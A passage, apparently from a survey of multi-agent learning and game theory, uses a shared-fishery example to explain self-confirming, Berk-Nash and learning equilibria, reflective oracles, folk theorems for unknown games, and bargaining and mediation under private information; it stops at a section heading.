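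The crews' mistake lasts only if they are very sure of it, because a crew that saw more than about a 6.5 percent chance of a favourable response would try a season in port. Fudenberg and Levine also showed that patient, long-lived learners in large populations experiment enough for their behaviour to approximate a Nash equilibrium. This experimentation may not end overfishing, since permanent overfishing can also be a Nash equilibrium.

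When two agents see each other's actions, a self-confirming equilibrium always leads to the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium. Replacing each agent's real policy with the one the other expects doesn't change play, because the expectations are right about everything that happens. After the replacement, neither agent is mistaken about the other's policy, so the new policies form a Nash equilibrium.

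With three agents, this can fail. Suppose two crews are considering sailing to a closed fishing ground, one by a northern route and one by a southern route, and a patrol boat can guard only one route. A crew gains 2 if its route is clear and loses 1 if it meets the patrol. The northern crew believes the patrol is in the north, the southern crew believes it is in the south, and both stay at home, so neither learns where the patrol is. In a Nash equilibrium, both crews would assign the same correct probability to the patrol being in the north. The northern crew would stay at home only if that probability was at least 2/3, and the southern crew only if it was at most 1/3, so they could not both stay at home.

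Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, also from 1993, is nearly the same idea. Each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agent will observe. In a later version, agents can also be wrong about the environment. This can happen even to the single boat with a fishery to itself. Suppose a depleted stock has a one-in-three chance of recovering in any season that the boat stays in port. Waiting is then worth 22.5 at δ = 0.9. A crew that believes depleted stocks never recover will instead fish hard for 1 a season, which is worth 10, and the stock will stay depleted, as the crew expected.

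Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo went further in 2016 and considered agents for whom every hypothesis they entertain is wrong. In their Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent has a set of models of what it will observe. It believes only the models that come closest to the truth, given how everyone behaves, and its policy is optimal under those beliefs. The distance from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

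D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) )

Here Q(y) is the true probability of observing y, Q_θ(y) is its probability under model θ, and the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the closest models when none is correct.

In the two-boat fishery, suppose that the second crew always restrains itself, and that storms prevent the first from overfishing in half of all seasons. The first crew considers only models in which a plentiful stock survives each season with some fixed probability, whatever anyone catches. If it overfishes whenever the weather is calm, the stock survives half of the calm seasons and all of the stormy ones, so the closest model has a survival probability of 3/4. Under that model restraint achieves nothing, so the crew keeps overfishing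 in calm weather, although each time it gains 1 and loses 1.35 in expected future value. The crew's own records contain evidence against the model, but more years of data will not correct the mistake, because the crew never compares calm seasons with stormy ones.

### How Bayesian learners approach a Nash equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer also asked when such mistakes would disappear. They studied a repeated game in which each agent knows its own payoffs and sees all past actions. Each agent starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to those beliefs. The agents need not share a prior or know one another's payoffs. The main condition, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, is that each agent gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually use.

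Their argument starts from the fact that a Bayesian with a grain of truth cannot keep making bad predictions. If a crew initially gives probability w to the other crew's real policy, it gives every sequence of events at least w times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the true and the predicted probability can therefore never exceed ln(1/w), however long the sequence. On average, this logarithm equals the sum of the expected divergences in all the seasons so far, so

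expected total divergence ≤ ln(1/w)

With w = 1/100, the total divergence over an infinite future is at most about 4.6. Each season in which the crew's probability for overfishing is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to that total, so there can be at most about 230 such seasons on average.

Once predictions are nearly right, the agents are close to a subjective equilibrium, because each is playing a best response to beliefs that nearly match what it will observe. The final step replaces each real policy with the expected one, as was done above for two crews. This works for any number of agents here because everyone sees every action and each agent believes that the others choose independently. So the agents eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small ε by changing policy.

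*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some date, or perhaps for ever, and will defect permanently after that date or after any defection. If Row is sure that Column will stop cooperating at stage 10, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is above 1/2, then Row's best response is to cooperate through stage 8 and defect from stage 9. Column considers that policy possible. The same is true of Row's best response to any other beliefs of this kind, so both agents have a grain of truth. Depending on their initial beliefs, they either cooperate for ever or both end up defecting for ever.

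### Why the condition is hard to meet

The example stops working if the agents also consider tit-for-tat. At a discount factor of 0.6, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and no policy in the set does that. Row might therefore use a policy that Column had ruled out. Adding that policy to Column's beliefs changes Column's best response, possibly to one that Row had ruled out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes this loop as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. A solution requires a set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

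John Nachbar argued in 1997 that sets with the natural properties do not exist for many games. In matching pennies, for example, Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. If Row can learn to predict any deterministic policy that it thinks Column might use, and Column uses one of them, Row will soon match nearly every time. Column's best reply is then to work out what Row expects and show the other side. If Row had considered that policy possible, it would have learned to predict it and would win again. The agents cannot both predict each other successfully and act on their predictions.

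Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate Nachbar's result as a conflict between four conditions:

- Each agent learns to predict the other.
- The set of policies stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomizing policy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
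- The set always contains a nearly best response for each agent.

The result covers games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others. The prisoner's dilemma has such an action, defection, so the result does not rule out the small set in Kalai and Lehrer's example.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. They added small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs in matching pennies. A Bayesian agent randomizes only if it thinks both actions are worth exactly the same, and such ties have probability zero, so neither agent randomizes. If the agents also learned to predict each other, the one that was losing would foresee its loss and change its action. They therefore never learn to predict each other and never reach the equilibrium.

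### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of policies that contains its own best responses. They used reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can toss coins and query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

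Letting the oracle randomize avoids a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the probability 0, and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to randomize in that case. In effect, the program is playing matching pennies against the oracle, and the only consistent outcome is the mixed equilibrium.

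An agent can use the oracle to find a best response. Scale all values to lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

( V(restrain) − V(overfish) + 1 ) / 2

If restraint is worth 0.46 and overfishing 0.40, the probability is 0.53. The oracle answers that this is above 1/2, so the crew restrains itself. If the two values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, and the crew's action may be too. The agent's policy is itself a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the set of policies the other agents consider possible.

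Nachbar's result does not apply to the set because the set violates its condition about deterministic policies. Given a list of every program that can consult the oracle, we can define a policy that at stage t does the opposite of what the t-th program would most likely do. This policy differs from every deterministic policy in the set, since each appears somewhere on the list. Foster and Young's objection fails because the set is countable and its agents cannot face payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This answer avoids the problem by restricting the payoffs, and does not show that learning would still succeed under the disturbances Foster and Young had in mind.

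Reflective oracles are not computable, but some are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell at any given time how close the guesses are. The algorithm of Leike and colleagues builds a table of rounded answers to the first few questions, checks in finite time that they are consistent, and extends the table one question at a time. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes earlier answers.

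Wyeth and colleagues completed the solution in 2025. They note that the 2016 paper only suggested that its set would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They prove that Bayesian agents with suitable beliefs over such a set eventually play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium of a known repeated game.

If the agents don't know the game, Bayesian learning can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The agent rewarded for matching repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. Each could win every round by changing its policy. But each began with a strong belief that any departure from its current policy would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever tries one.

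Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. A crew using this method would sometimes try restraint, because it would sometimes draw the hypothesis that restraint would be returned. The crew must act on each draw long enough for the results to matter. At δ = 0.9, it takes about 22 seasons to cover nine-tenths of the discounted future. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over their class of environments, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1, even if the game is not a repeated one. However, the guarantee concerns only what an agent can still achieve. A crew that destroyed its stock for good while experimenting would count as successful if it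 made the most of what was left.

A more basic doubt is whether all the agents would consult the same oracle, as the proofs assume. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Different oracles can settle the same questions in different ways, so sharing one means agreeing in advance on how to settle mutual expectations. The agents no longer need a common prior, but they do need this agreement, which serves part of the same purpose. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers reflective oracles an excellent approach to agents that are part of their own environment, but names the model's continued assumption of unlimited computing power as the main limitation.

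### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues have their agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two crews share a plentiful stock for only one season, and the first thinks there is a probability s that the other will make the same choice as it does. If the first crew shows restraint, it expects a payoff of 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s. If it overfishes, it expects 2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 2s. Restraint is better when s is above 3/4.

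This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends overfishing for every s, because the other crew's choice does not depend on this crew's choice, and overfishing gains 1 whatever the other crew does. For exact copies, Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view. They also argue that preferring simple hypotheses leads to a belief in similarity, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

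They define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about a world that includes itself, and prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if those agents have a grain of truth. They then construct idealized agents that meet this condition, using an alternative to reflective oracles. The beliefs that support cooperation can still be false after convergence. If two crews always restrain themselves, neither learns how the other would have responded to overfishing. The crews could therefore protect the stock for years because they overestimate how similar they are, much as crews can keep it depleted because they are wrong about how stubborn the other is.

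### Policies that need no beliefs

An ex post equilibrium avoids these problems by requiring that nobody would want to change policy even after learning every agent's type and every other unknown fact. If θ stands for all of these, the condition is

Vᵢ(π; θ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; θ) for every agent i, every θ and every policy πᵢ′

A Bayesian equilibrium needs this inequality to hold only on average over θ, weighted by the agents' beliefs. In the fishery at δ = 0.9, permanent restraint is an equilibrium whenever the recovery chance is at least 1/18, so crews that know the chance is at least that high can restrain themselves without any belief about its exact value.

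Uncertainty about patience is much harder to handle. Suppose each crew's discount factor is either 0.9 or 0, and only that crew knows which. An impatient crew always overfishes, and a patient crew facing one does best to overfish from the first season, earning 11 instead of 10.45. In an ex post equilibrium, a patient crew's policy must be a best response to both an impatient partner and a patient one, so it must overfish at the start and continue for as long as its partner does. Two patient crews will then behave like impatient ones and ruin the stock. In a Bayesian equilibrium, they could start with restraint unless each thought the other was more than about 97 percent likely to be impatient.

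An ex post equilibrium may not exist. In matching pennies, Row's equilibrium probability of showing heads depends on Column's payoffs. If Row does not know them, no single probability is right for all the payoffs Column might have.

A robust stochastic game replaces beliefs about the transition probabilities with a set of possibilities. Each agent evaluates its policy by the worst case in the set. With the other agents' policies fixed, its values satisfy

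Vᵢ(s) = max over πᵢ of min over P in U(s) of E[ rᵢ + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′) ]

where U(s) is the set of transition probabilities that the agents consider possible in state s. Erim Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall proved in 2011 that finite discounted games of this kind have equilibria in stationary policies, under suitable conditions on the sets.

Caution can help or harm the fish. Suppose the crews know only that a plentiful stock survives a season of overfishing by one boat with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the probability were 0.7, one season of overfishing would be worth 30.19, slightly more than the 30 from restraint. A cautious crew uses 0.3, which makes overfishing worth 29.11, so it restrains itself. But if the crews also know only that a depleted stock recovers with a probability between 0.01 and 1, cautious crews will plan for 0.01, decide that waiting is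 not worthwhile, and take what is left, even if the stock would have recovered the next season. The results depend on which probabilities the modeller allows, just as Bayesian results depend on the prior.

### Equilibrium between learning algorithms

In 2002, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed treating the choice of a learning algorithm as the agent's strategy. In a learning equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to a different algorithm, whichever game in some broad class the agents are playing. Brafman and Tennenholtz also require efficiency, which means that the agents must reach a good payoff, and a deviation must stop being profitable, within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game. They compare average payoffs over long runs and ignore gains below some small ε.

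Their algorithm for two agents starts with joint exploration. The agents follow a fixed timetable that takes them through every joint action once. In a fishery whose stock can't run down, the timetable lasts four seasons:

| Season | First crew | Second crew | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 |
| **2** | Restrains | Overfishes | 1, 4 |
| **3** | Overfishes | Restrains | 4, 1 |
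| **4** | Overfishes | Overfishes | 2, 2 |

Both crews see all the payoffs, so after four seasons they know the game. They then calculate a Nash equilibrium, using a fixed rule to choose one if there are several, and play it from then on.

If one crew departs from the timetable or the equilibrium, the other stops trying to maximize its own payoff and tries to minimize the offender's. If it does not yet know the whole game, it uses R-Max, an algorithm that explores by making optimistic assumptions about untried actions. Here, it assumes that every untested joint action would give the offender the lowest possible payoff. Either the assumption is correct and the punishment works, or the punisher learns a new entry in the payoff table. There are only four entries, so the offender cannot profit from the punisher's ignorance for long.

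In this fishery, both crews overfish in the equilibrium of a single season, so they explore honestly and then get 2 each in every later season. They can get more under a variant in which, after exploring, they play the joint action with the highest total payoff. The same threat of punishment deters deviation. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the second crew is about to restrain itself in season 3, when it will get only 1. If it follows the timetable, it gets 1, then 2, then 3 a season, which is worth 27.1. If it overfishes, it gets 2 that season and no more than 2 in any later season, which is worth at most 20. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that every repeated game in which agents see each other's actions and payoffs has a learning equilibrium that maximizes the total payoff, provided that the agents can pay one another compensation.

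If agents can't see each other's payoffs, a learning equilibrium may not exist, because an agent that doesn't know what the other wants may be unable to punish it. Agents with identical payoffs don't have this problem. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives an algorithm that brings them close to the best value of an unknown stochastic game in polynomial time, even with imperfect monitoring. Exploration becomes dangerous when stocks can run down. The timetable ends with both boats overfishing, which would deplete the real fishery. If depleted stocks never recovered, the crews would learn this too late.

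Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, consider people or firms that deploy learning agents to act for them. They propose that the designers aim for a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, in which no designer gains by using a different learning algorithm and the payoffs are the best possible according to a stated measure of welfare. In their algorithms, called learning tit-for-tat, agents learn policies that maximize this measure on a set schedule, and punish a partner if they detect it doing otherwise. A game usually has many learning equilibria, so designers who each choose one independently may end up with a bad combination, but they can use a shared welfare measure to decide which to choose.

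It is difficult to catch a partner cheating when its behaviour is partly random. Suppose the schedule tells each crew to overfish in 10 percent of seasons to explore, and each punishes the other if it counts five or more such seasons out of 20. An honest crew will trigger punishment in about 4 percent of 20-season periods, while a crew that cheats by overfishing 20 percent of the time will escape punishment in about 63 percent of them. An earlier version of Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* also treats the easier case of "perfect policy monitoring", in which agents can check each other's policies.

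The designers also have to agree on how to measure welfare. Suppose one plan gives the first agent 5 and the second 2, another gives each of them 3, and agents that follow different plans get 1 each. A designer who maximizes the total will choose the first plan, while one who maximizes the smallest payoff will choose the second. Each agent will then treat the other as a defector and punish it, although both designers wanted to cooperate. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* that most test environments hide this difficulty because they have only one cooperative outcome that all the agents can accept.

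### Folk theorems for an unknown game

Patient agents can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a game they know. Thomas Wiseman showed in 2005 that the range need not be much smaller when they start out not knowing the game. In his model, chance selects one of several payoff tables, and the agents then play that game repeatedly, seeing each other's actions and receiving the same information about the table. A rule might assign to each table a feasible set of payoffs that gives every agent more than it could guarantee itself. For any such rule, if the agents are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they experiment until they are nearly sure which table they have, and then get close to the payoffs assigned to it.

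For example, two crews may know that mutual overfishing yields each of them 2 a season, but not whether mutual restraint will yield 3 or 1. They can agree to try restraint for ten seasons, then keep it if it yields 3 and drop it if it yields 1. Each crew loses at most 10 if the trial fails and gains nearly 100 in total if it succeeds, at δ = 0.99. If one crew refuses to take part, the other treats it like any other offender.

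Wiseman extended the theorem in 2012 to agents who learn partly from their own payoffs, which the others cannot see. The difficulty is that an agent may know which game it is in without knowing whether the others know. In 2014 Yuichi Yamamoto studied two agents who also see only noisy private signals of each other's actions. He found equilibria in which they eventually do as well as they would if both knew the game and used policies that remain best responses whatever each believes about the other's past. In 2019 he proved a folk theorem for stochastic games with a hidden state that keeps changing. It requires, roughly, that the payoffs very patient agents can get do not depend on their initial beliefs about the state. Renault and Ziliotto's hidden game must violate his conditions, because its equilibrium payoffs do not converge as the agents become more patient.

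Wiseman's agents still share a prior over the possible tables, but it has little effect on their final payoffs, because they learn the truth early in a long future. Fudenberg and Yamamoto removed the need for a shared prior in 2010. If public signals are informative enough about the game and about who has deviated, the agents have ex post equilibria with nearly the same range of payoffs as in a known game. This result does not help the crews of uncertain patience, because impatient crews value the future too little for any promise or threat to affect them.

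All these folk theorems also allow bad equilibria. The table compares the main concepts by what they demand of the agents and what they deliver:

| Concept | What agents must know | Does one always exist? | Does it secure welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-confirming equilibrium** | Their own payoffs, and how others act in situations that actually arise | Yes in finite games, since every Nash equilibrium is one | No. Crews may never test restraint |
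| **Subjective equilibrium** | Enough to predict what they will observe under their present policies | Yes in finite games, for the same reason | No. False beliefs about the environment can also last |
| **Berk-Nash equilibrium** | Which of their models fits best, even if all are wrong | Yes, under mild technical conditions | No. More data may not correct the error |
| **Ex post equilibrium** | Their own type, and the policy that each type of the others uses | No | No. It can rule out cooperation that beliefs would support |
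| **Robust equilibrium** | The others' policies and a set of possible transition odds | Yes in finite discounted games with suitable sets | No. Caution may protect a healthy stock and give up on a depleted one |
| **Learning equilibrium** | The class of possible games and the algorithms that others use | Yes in repeated games if agents see each other's actions and payoffs, but not in general | Only if the algorithms maximize a measure of welfare on which the designers agree |

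## Agreeing on rules when agents hold private information

A good rule often depends on facts that only some members of a group know, such as how much a crew would lose by staying in port. The crews can ask one another, but a crew may gain by exaggerating its loss if its answer affects what it must do or what the others pay it. A self-governing group also has no trusted official to collect the answers in confidence. Its arrangements must be self-enforcing given what its members know, so they have to give members a reason to tell the truth as well as to obey.

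### A bargain over a private cost

Suppose one crew, the buyer, would gain 5 if another crew, the seller, stayed in port for a season. Staying in port costs the seller either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer can offer to pay the seller to stay in port, and a deal is worthwhile at either cost.

If the buyer knew the cost, it could always get a deal by offering slightly more. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study payments of this kind between learning agents, with no outside party supplying the money. They prove that in two-player games, neither player ends up worse off than without payments. But they assume whoever sets the payments knows the whole game.

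If a buyer that does not know the cost offers 1, the seller accepts only when its cost is 1, so the buyer gains 4 half the time, or 2 on average. If the buyer offers 4, the seller always accepts and the buyer gains 1. The buyer therefore offers 1, and half the time the crews miss a deal that would have been worth 1 to them in total.

Asking the seller for its cost does not help, because a seller with a cost of 1 would claim 4. The buyer could discourage this lie by dealing with a seller that claims 4 only with probability q. A seller with a cost of 1 would then gain 3q by lying, so the buyer must pay it 1 + 3q for an honest answer. The buyer's average gain is

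½ · (4 − 3q) + ½ · q = 2 − q

which is highest when q is 0. That brings the buyer back to its original offer of 1.

A fixed price of 4 would solve this problem. The seller would always accept, and the buyer would gain 1 and the seller 1.5 on average, raising the total from 2 to 2.5. But the buyer would rather make its own offer, so the crews would have to adopt the price as a rule beforehand. Letting the seller name the price would also work. The seller knows that the deal is worth 5 to the buyer before payment, so it asks for just under 5 and gets a deal every time, but this leaves the buyer with almost nothing.

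### When both sides have private information

Now suppose the buyer's gain is also private, and is either 5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A deal is worthwhile in three of the four combinations, all except a cost of 4 with a gain of 1.5. No single price works in all three, because a seller with a cost of 4 needs at least 4 and a buyer who gains 1.5 will pay at most 1.5.

More elaborate rules fail too. Suppose the crews make every worthwhile deal. A buyer that reports a gain of 1.5 then gets a deal half the time, and it must pay no more than 1.5 per deal on average, or a buyer that did gain 1.5 would refuse to take part. A buyer that gains 5 could make the same report and profit by at least 3.5 half the time, so an honest report must earn it at least 1.75 on average. A seller with a cost of 1 could claim a cost of 4 and profit by at least 3 half the time, so an honest report must earn it at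 least 1.5. The buyer gains 5 half the time and the seller's cost is 1 half the time, so the crews' combined profit must average at least (1.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.625. The deals produce only (4 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 1.375 on average, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 0.25.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a shortfall is unavoidable if the seller's cost and the buyer's gain can each fall anywhere in a range and the two ranges overlap. They assume that the two values are independent, both sides are risk-neutral, and either can refuse to take part once it knows its own value. The result depends on the ranges being continuous. If the cost is 1 or 4 and the gain is 0 or 3, for example, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal, but it no longer does if every value in between has even a small positive probability density.

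The smallest outside subsidy that would make all worthwhile deals possible is

∫ F(t) · (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the probability that the cost is below t, G(t) is the probability that the gain is below t, and the integral runs from the lowest possible gain to the highest possible cost. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6. That is as much as all the worthwhile deals would produce on average.

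The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, one can build an equivalent procedure in which the two traders report their values to a broker, who works out what each would have done in that equilibrium and carries out the result. Neither trader can gain by lying to the broker, because it could then have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different value, and the original would not have been in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to show that no procedure with honest reports succeeds.

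Bargaining can still capture most of the value. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when the buyer's gain and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure produces a deal only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A simple procedure that achieves this is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Sellers ask for more than their cost and buyers usually offer less than their gain, so about 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail. Only about 16 percent of the total value is lost, because the deals that fail are the least valuable ones.

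A group that wants the rest could look for outside money, but whoever provides it would be another agent in the game. The members could also agree on a rule before they know their own values. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that rules without subsidies can then achieve every worthwhile deal. In the example with a shortfall of 0.25, each crew could pay 0.125 in advance, leaving the buyer with 0.75 on average and the seller with 0.625. A buyer that already knew it would gain only 1.5 would refuse, because it would expect to make nothing on the deals and would lose the 0.125. A group can therefore adopt such a rule more easily before its members know how it will affect them.

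The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader no matter how much money the trader already has. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they are willing to pay.

### Mediators without power

In these bargains, the crews could refuse to take part, but once they joined, the rule determined who stayed in port and who paid. Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson separately defined a weaker kind of arrangement in 1986, in which the agents remain free to act as they like. In a communication equilibrium, a mediator privately asks each agent for its type, then privately recommends an action to each according to a rule that everybody knows. The rule is an equilibrium if no agent gains by lying, by disobeying, or by doing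 both:

E[ uᵢ(a, θ) | θᵢ, report θᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(d(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ) | θᵢ, report θᵢ′ ]

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, θ is the list of true types, and a is the list of recommended actions. The condition must hold for every agent i, every type θᵢ, every report θᵢ′ (true or false), and every plan d for what to do after each recommendation. If each agent has only one possible type, there is nothing to report and the definition reduces to correlated equilibrium.

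An agent can gain by lying about its type and then disobeying the mediator, even when an honest agent would obey. In the fishery with patient and impatient crews, a mediator could ask both crews for their types and recommend restraint only if both say they are patient. An impatient crew will overfish regardless, which gets it 4 if the other crew restrains itself and 2 otherwise, so it will claim to be patient and then overfish.

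No other rule solves this problem, because an impatient crew gives whichever answer makes the other crew more likely to restrain itself. It would answer honestly only if the other crew showed restraint at least as often after it admitted impatience as after it claimed patience, but the mediator wants the opposite. Asking crews for their type works only when different types want different things from the group.

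The agents have to trust the mediator to keep their reports private and to follow the announced rule. Zhang and Zhu consider a stochastic game with private types in which a designer with its own goals controls one of several signal sources, and the agents choose which source to use. The designer cannot change their payoffs or force them to act, but it can steer them towards an equilibrium it prefers. Zhang and Zhu note that the designer could be an adversary.

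Agents can sometimes replace the mediator by talking among themselves. For example, two crews that need a fair coin flip can each call out 0 or 1 at the same time and count matching numbers as heads. As long as one crew picks its number at random, the result is heads half the time whatever the other crew does. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler called this a jointly controlled lottery. But both crews see the result, so the lottery cannot provide the private recommendations that helped the drivers in the game of chicken.

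For one-shot games with at least four agents, Forges showed in 1990 that private conversations can reproduce any communication equilibrium. Roughly, the agents send each message in parts through several others, so that no messenger learns the whole message and the others can detect a messenger that changes its part. Private conversations can't do this in general for two agents. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 that two agents can use cryptography to produce private correlated recommendations if neither has enough computing power to break the codes.

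### Private costs that change over time

The bargains so far happened once, but if the crews meet every season and their costs keep changing, a crew that gains nothing from today's rule may still want to preserve it for later. Suppose the buyer's gain and the seller's cost are drawn afresh each season, and a crew that skips the 0.125 fee can never take part again. A buyer that gains only 1.5 this season loses 0.125 by paying, but keeps an average of 0.75 in every later season, while the seller keeps 0.625. Both will pay the fee if δ is at least 1/6.

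Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, developed a general method for groups whose members can pay one another. Each agent's report affects the group's decision and therefore the others' expected payoffs. The others pay the agent an amount equal to the change in those payoffs, so it gains by making the report that is best for the group. The method requires that an agent's private information not directly affect the others' payoffs or how their private information changes. The payments are then self-enforcing if the agents are patient enough, their private information keeps changing, and they have an equilibrium to use as a punishment.

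Escobar and Toikka (2013), in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, showed that patient agents can do almost as well without money. Their theorem has these main conditions:

- Each agent's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on its own type, but not on the others' types.
- Types change at random, independently across agents and regardless of what anyone does, and every combination of types keeps recurring.
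- Agents see one another's actions and can send public messages in every round.
- The target payoffs are efficient, meaning that nobody could get more without somebody getting less.
- Each agent gets more than the others could hold it to by repeating one fixed joint action.
- With three or more agents, the possible payoffs vary enough for the group to punish one agent without punishing the others.

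Under these conditions, as δ approaches 1, there are perfect Bayesian equilibria whose payoffs come as close as desired to the target.

Their example of two firms that share a market also applies to two crews that send out only one boat each season. Suppose a season's catch is worth 5. Fishing costs the first crew 1 or 3 and the second crew 2 or 4. Each crew's two costs are equally common in the long run. The crew with the lower cost should fish. If both report their costs honestly, the second crew goes out only when its cost is 2 and the first crew's is 3, which is a quarter of the time. But if nobody checks the reports, each crew will always claim the lower of its two possible costs.

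One solution is to give each crew a quota of reports. Over 100 seasons, a crew can report its lower cost only 50 times. If costs are drawn afresh each season, a crew does best to use those reports when its cost really is low. The quota fails if costs tend to persist. Suppose each crew's cost stays the same from one season to the next with probability 0.9. The second crew can then report a cost of 2 exactly when the first reported 3 the season before. This uses the right number of reports, but it sends the second crew out in 45 percent of seasons instead of 25:

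| Average payoff per season | First crew | Second crew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report honestly** | 2.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| **The second crew exploits the quota** | 2.10 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

The total of 3 is no better than if the first crew fished every season and nobody reported anything.

Escobar and Toikka replace the quota with a stricter test. It compares how often a crew reports each cost with the true probability, separately for every combination of last season's reports and the other crew's current report. After reporting 4, for example, an honest second crew reports 2 about one time in ten. The cheating crew fails because it does so every time the first crew has just reported 3. From then on, the group ignores its reports and replaces them with random ones drawn from the true probabilities.

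With a suitable margin for error, an honest crew almost always passes, whatever the other does. It also sees reports from the other crew, real or simulated, that look like honest ones. By being honest, the first crew can therefore guarantee itself nearly 2.5, and the second nearly 0.75. These payoffs are efficient, so if either crew got much more, the other would fall below its guarantee, which cannot happen in equilibrium. The argument does not require anyone to be honest in equilibrium, and it works without calculating what each crew believes.

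The group can run this test without a trusted party. The reports are public, so anyone can do the arithmetic, and a jointly controlled lottery can supply the random numbers. To make crews act on the result, the group punishes any crew that goes out of turn and then rewards those who carried out the punishment.

The method fails if types never change. A crew that always reports a cost of 2 then looks the same as a crew whose cost is always 2, so the others can't detect a lie from the record of reports. Escobar and Toikka point out that, by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, some games with permanent types remain inefficient however patient the agents are. The more slowly types change, the more patient the agents must be. Crews whose costs change once in a thousand seasons would need to care about thousands of future seasons.

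Real crews could also break other conditions. A crew's cost may depend on how hard it fished last year, or its private knowledge may concern the stock, which affects everyone's payoffs. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, allow for both, as well as for correlated types and imperfect monitoring. They study equilibria in which agents report truthfully, and reduce the problem for very patient agents to one-shot games with payments, where changes in an agent's future payoffs take the place of money. They describe a set of payoffs that agents can achieve in this setting, which need not include efficient ones. In an earlier draft with the same title, Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013) also obtained a folk theorem for correlated types. If the crews' costs rise and fall together, each crew's report is evidence about whether the other's is true.

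### Disagreement about what is fair

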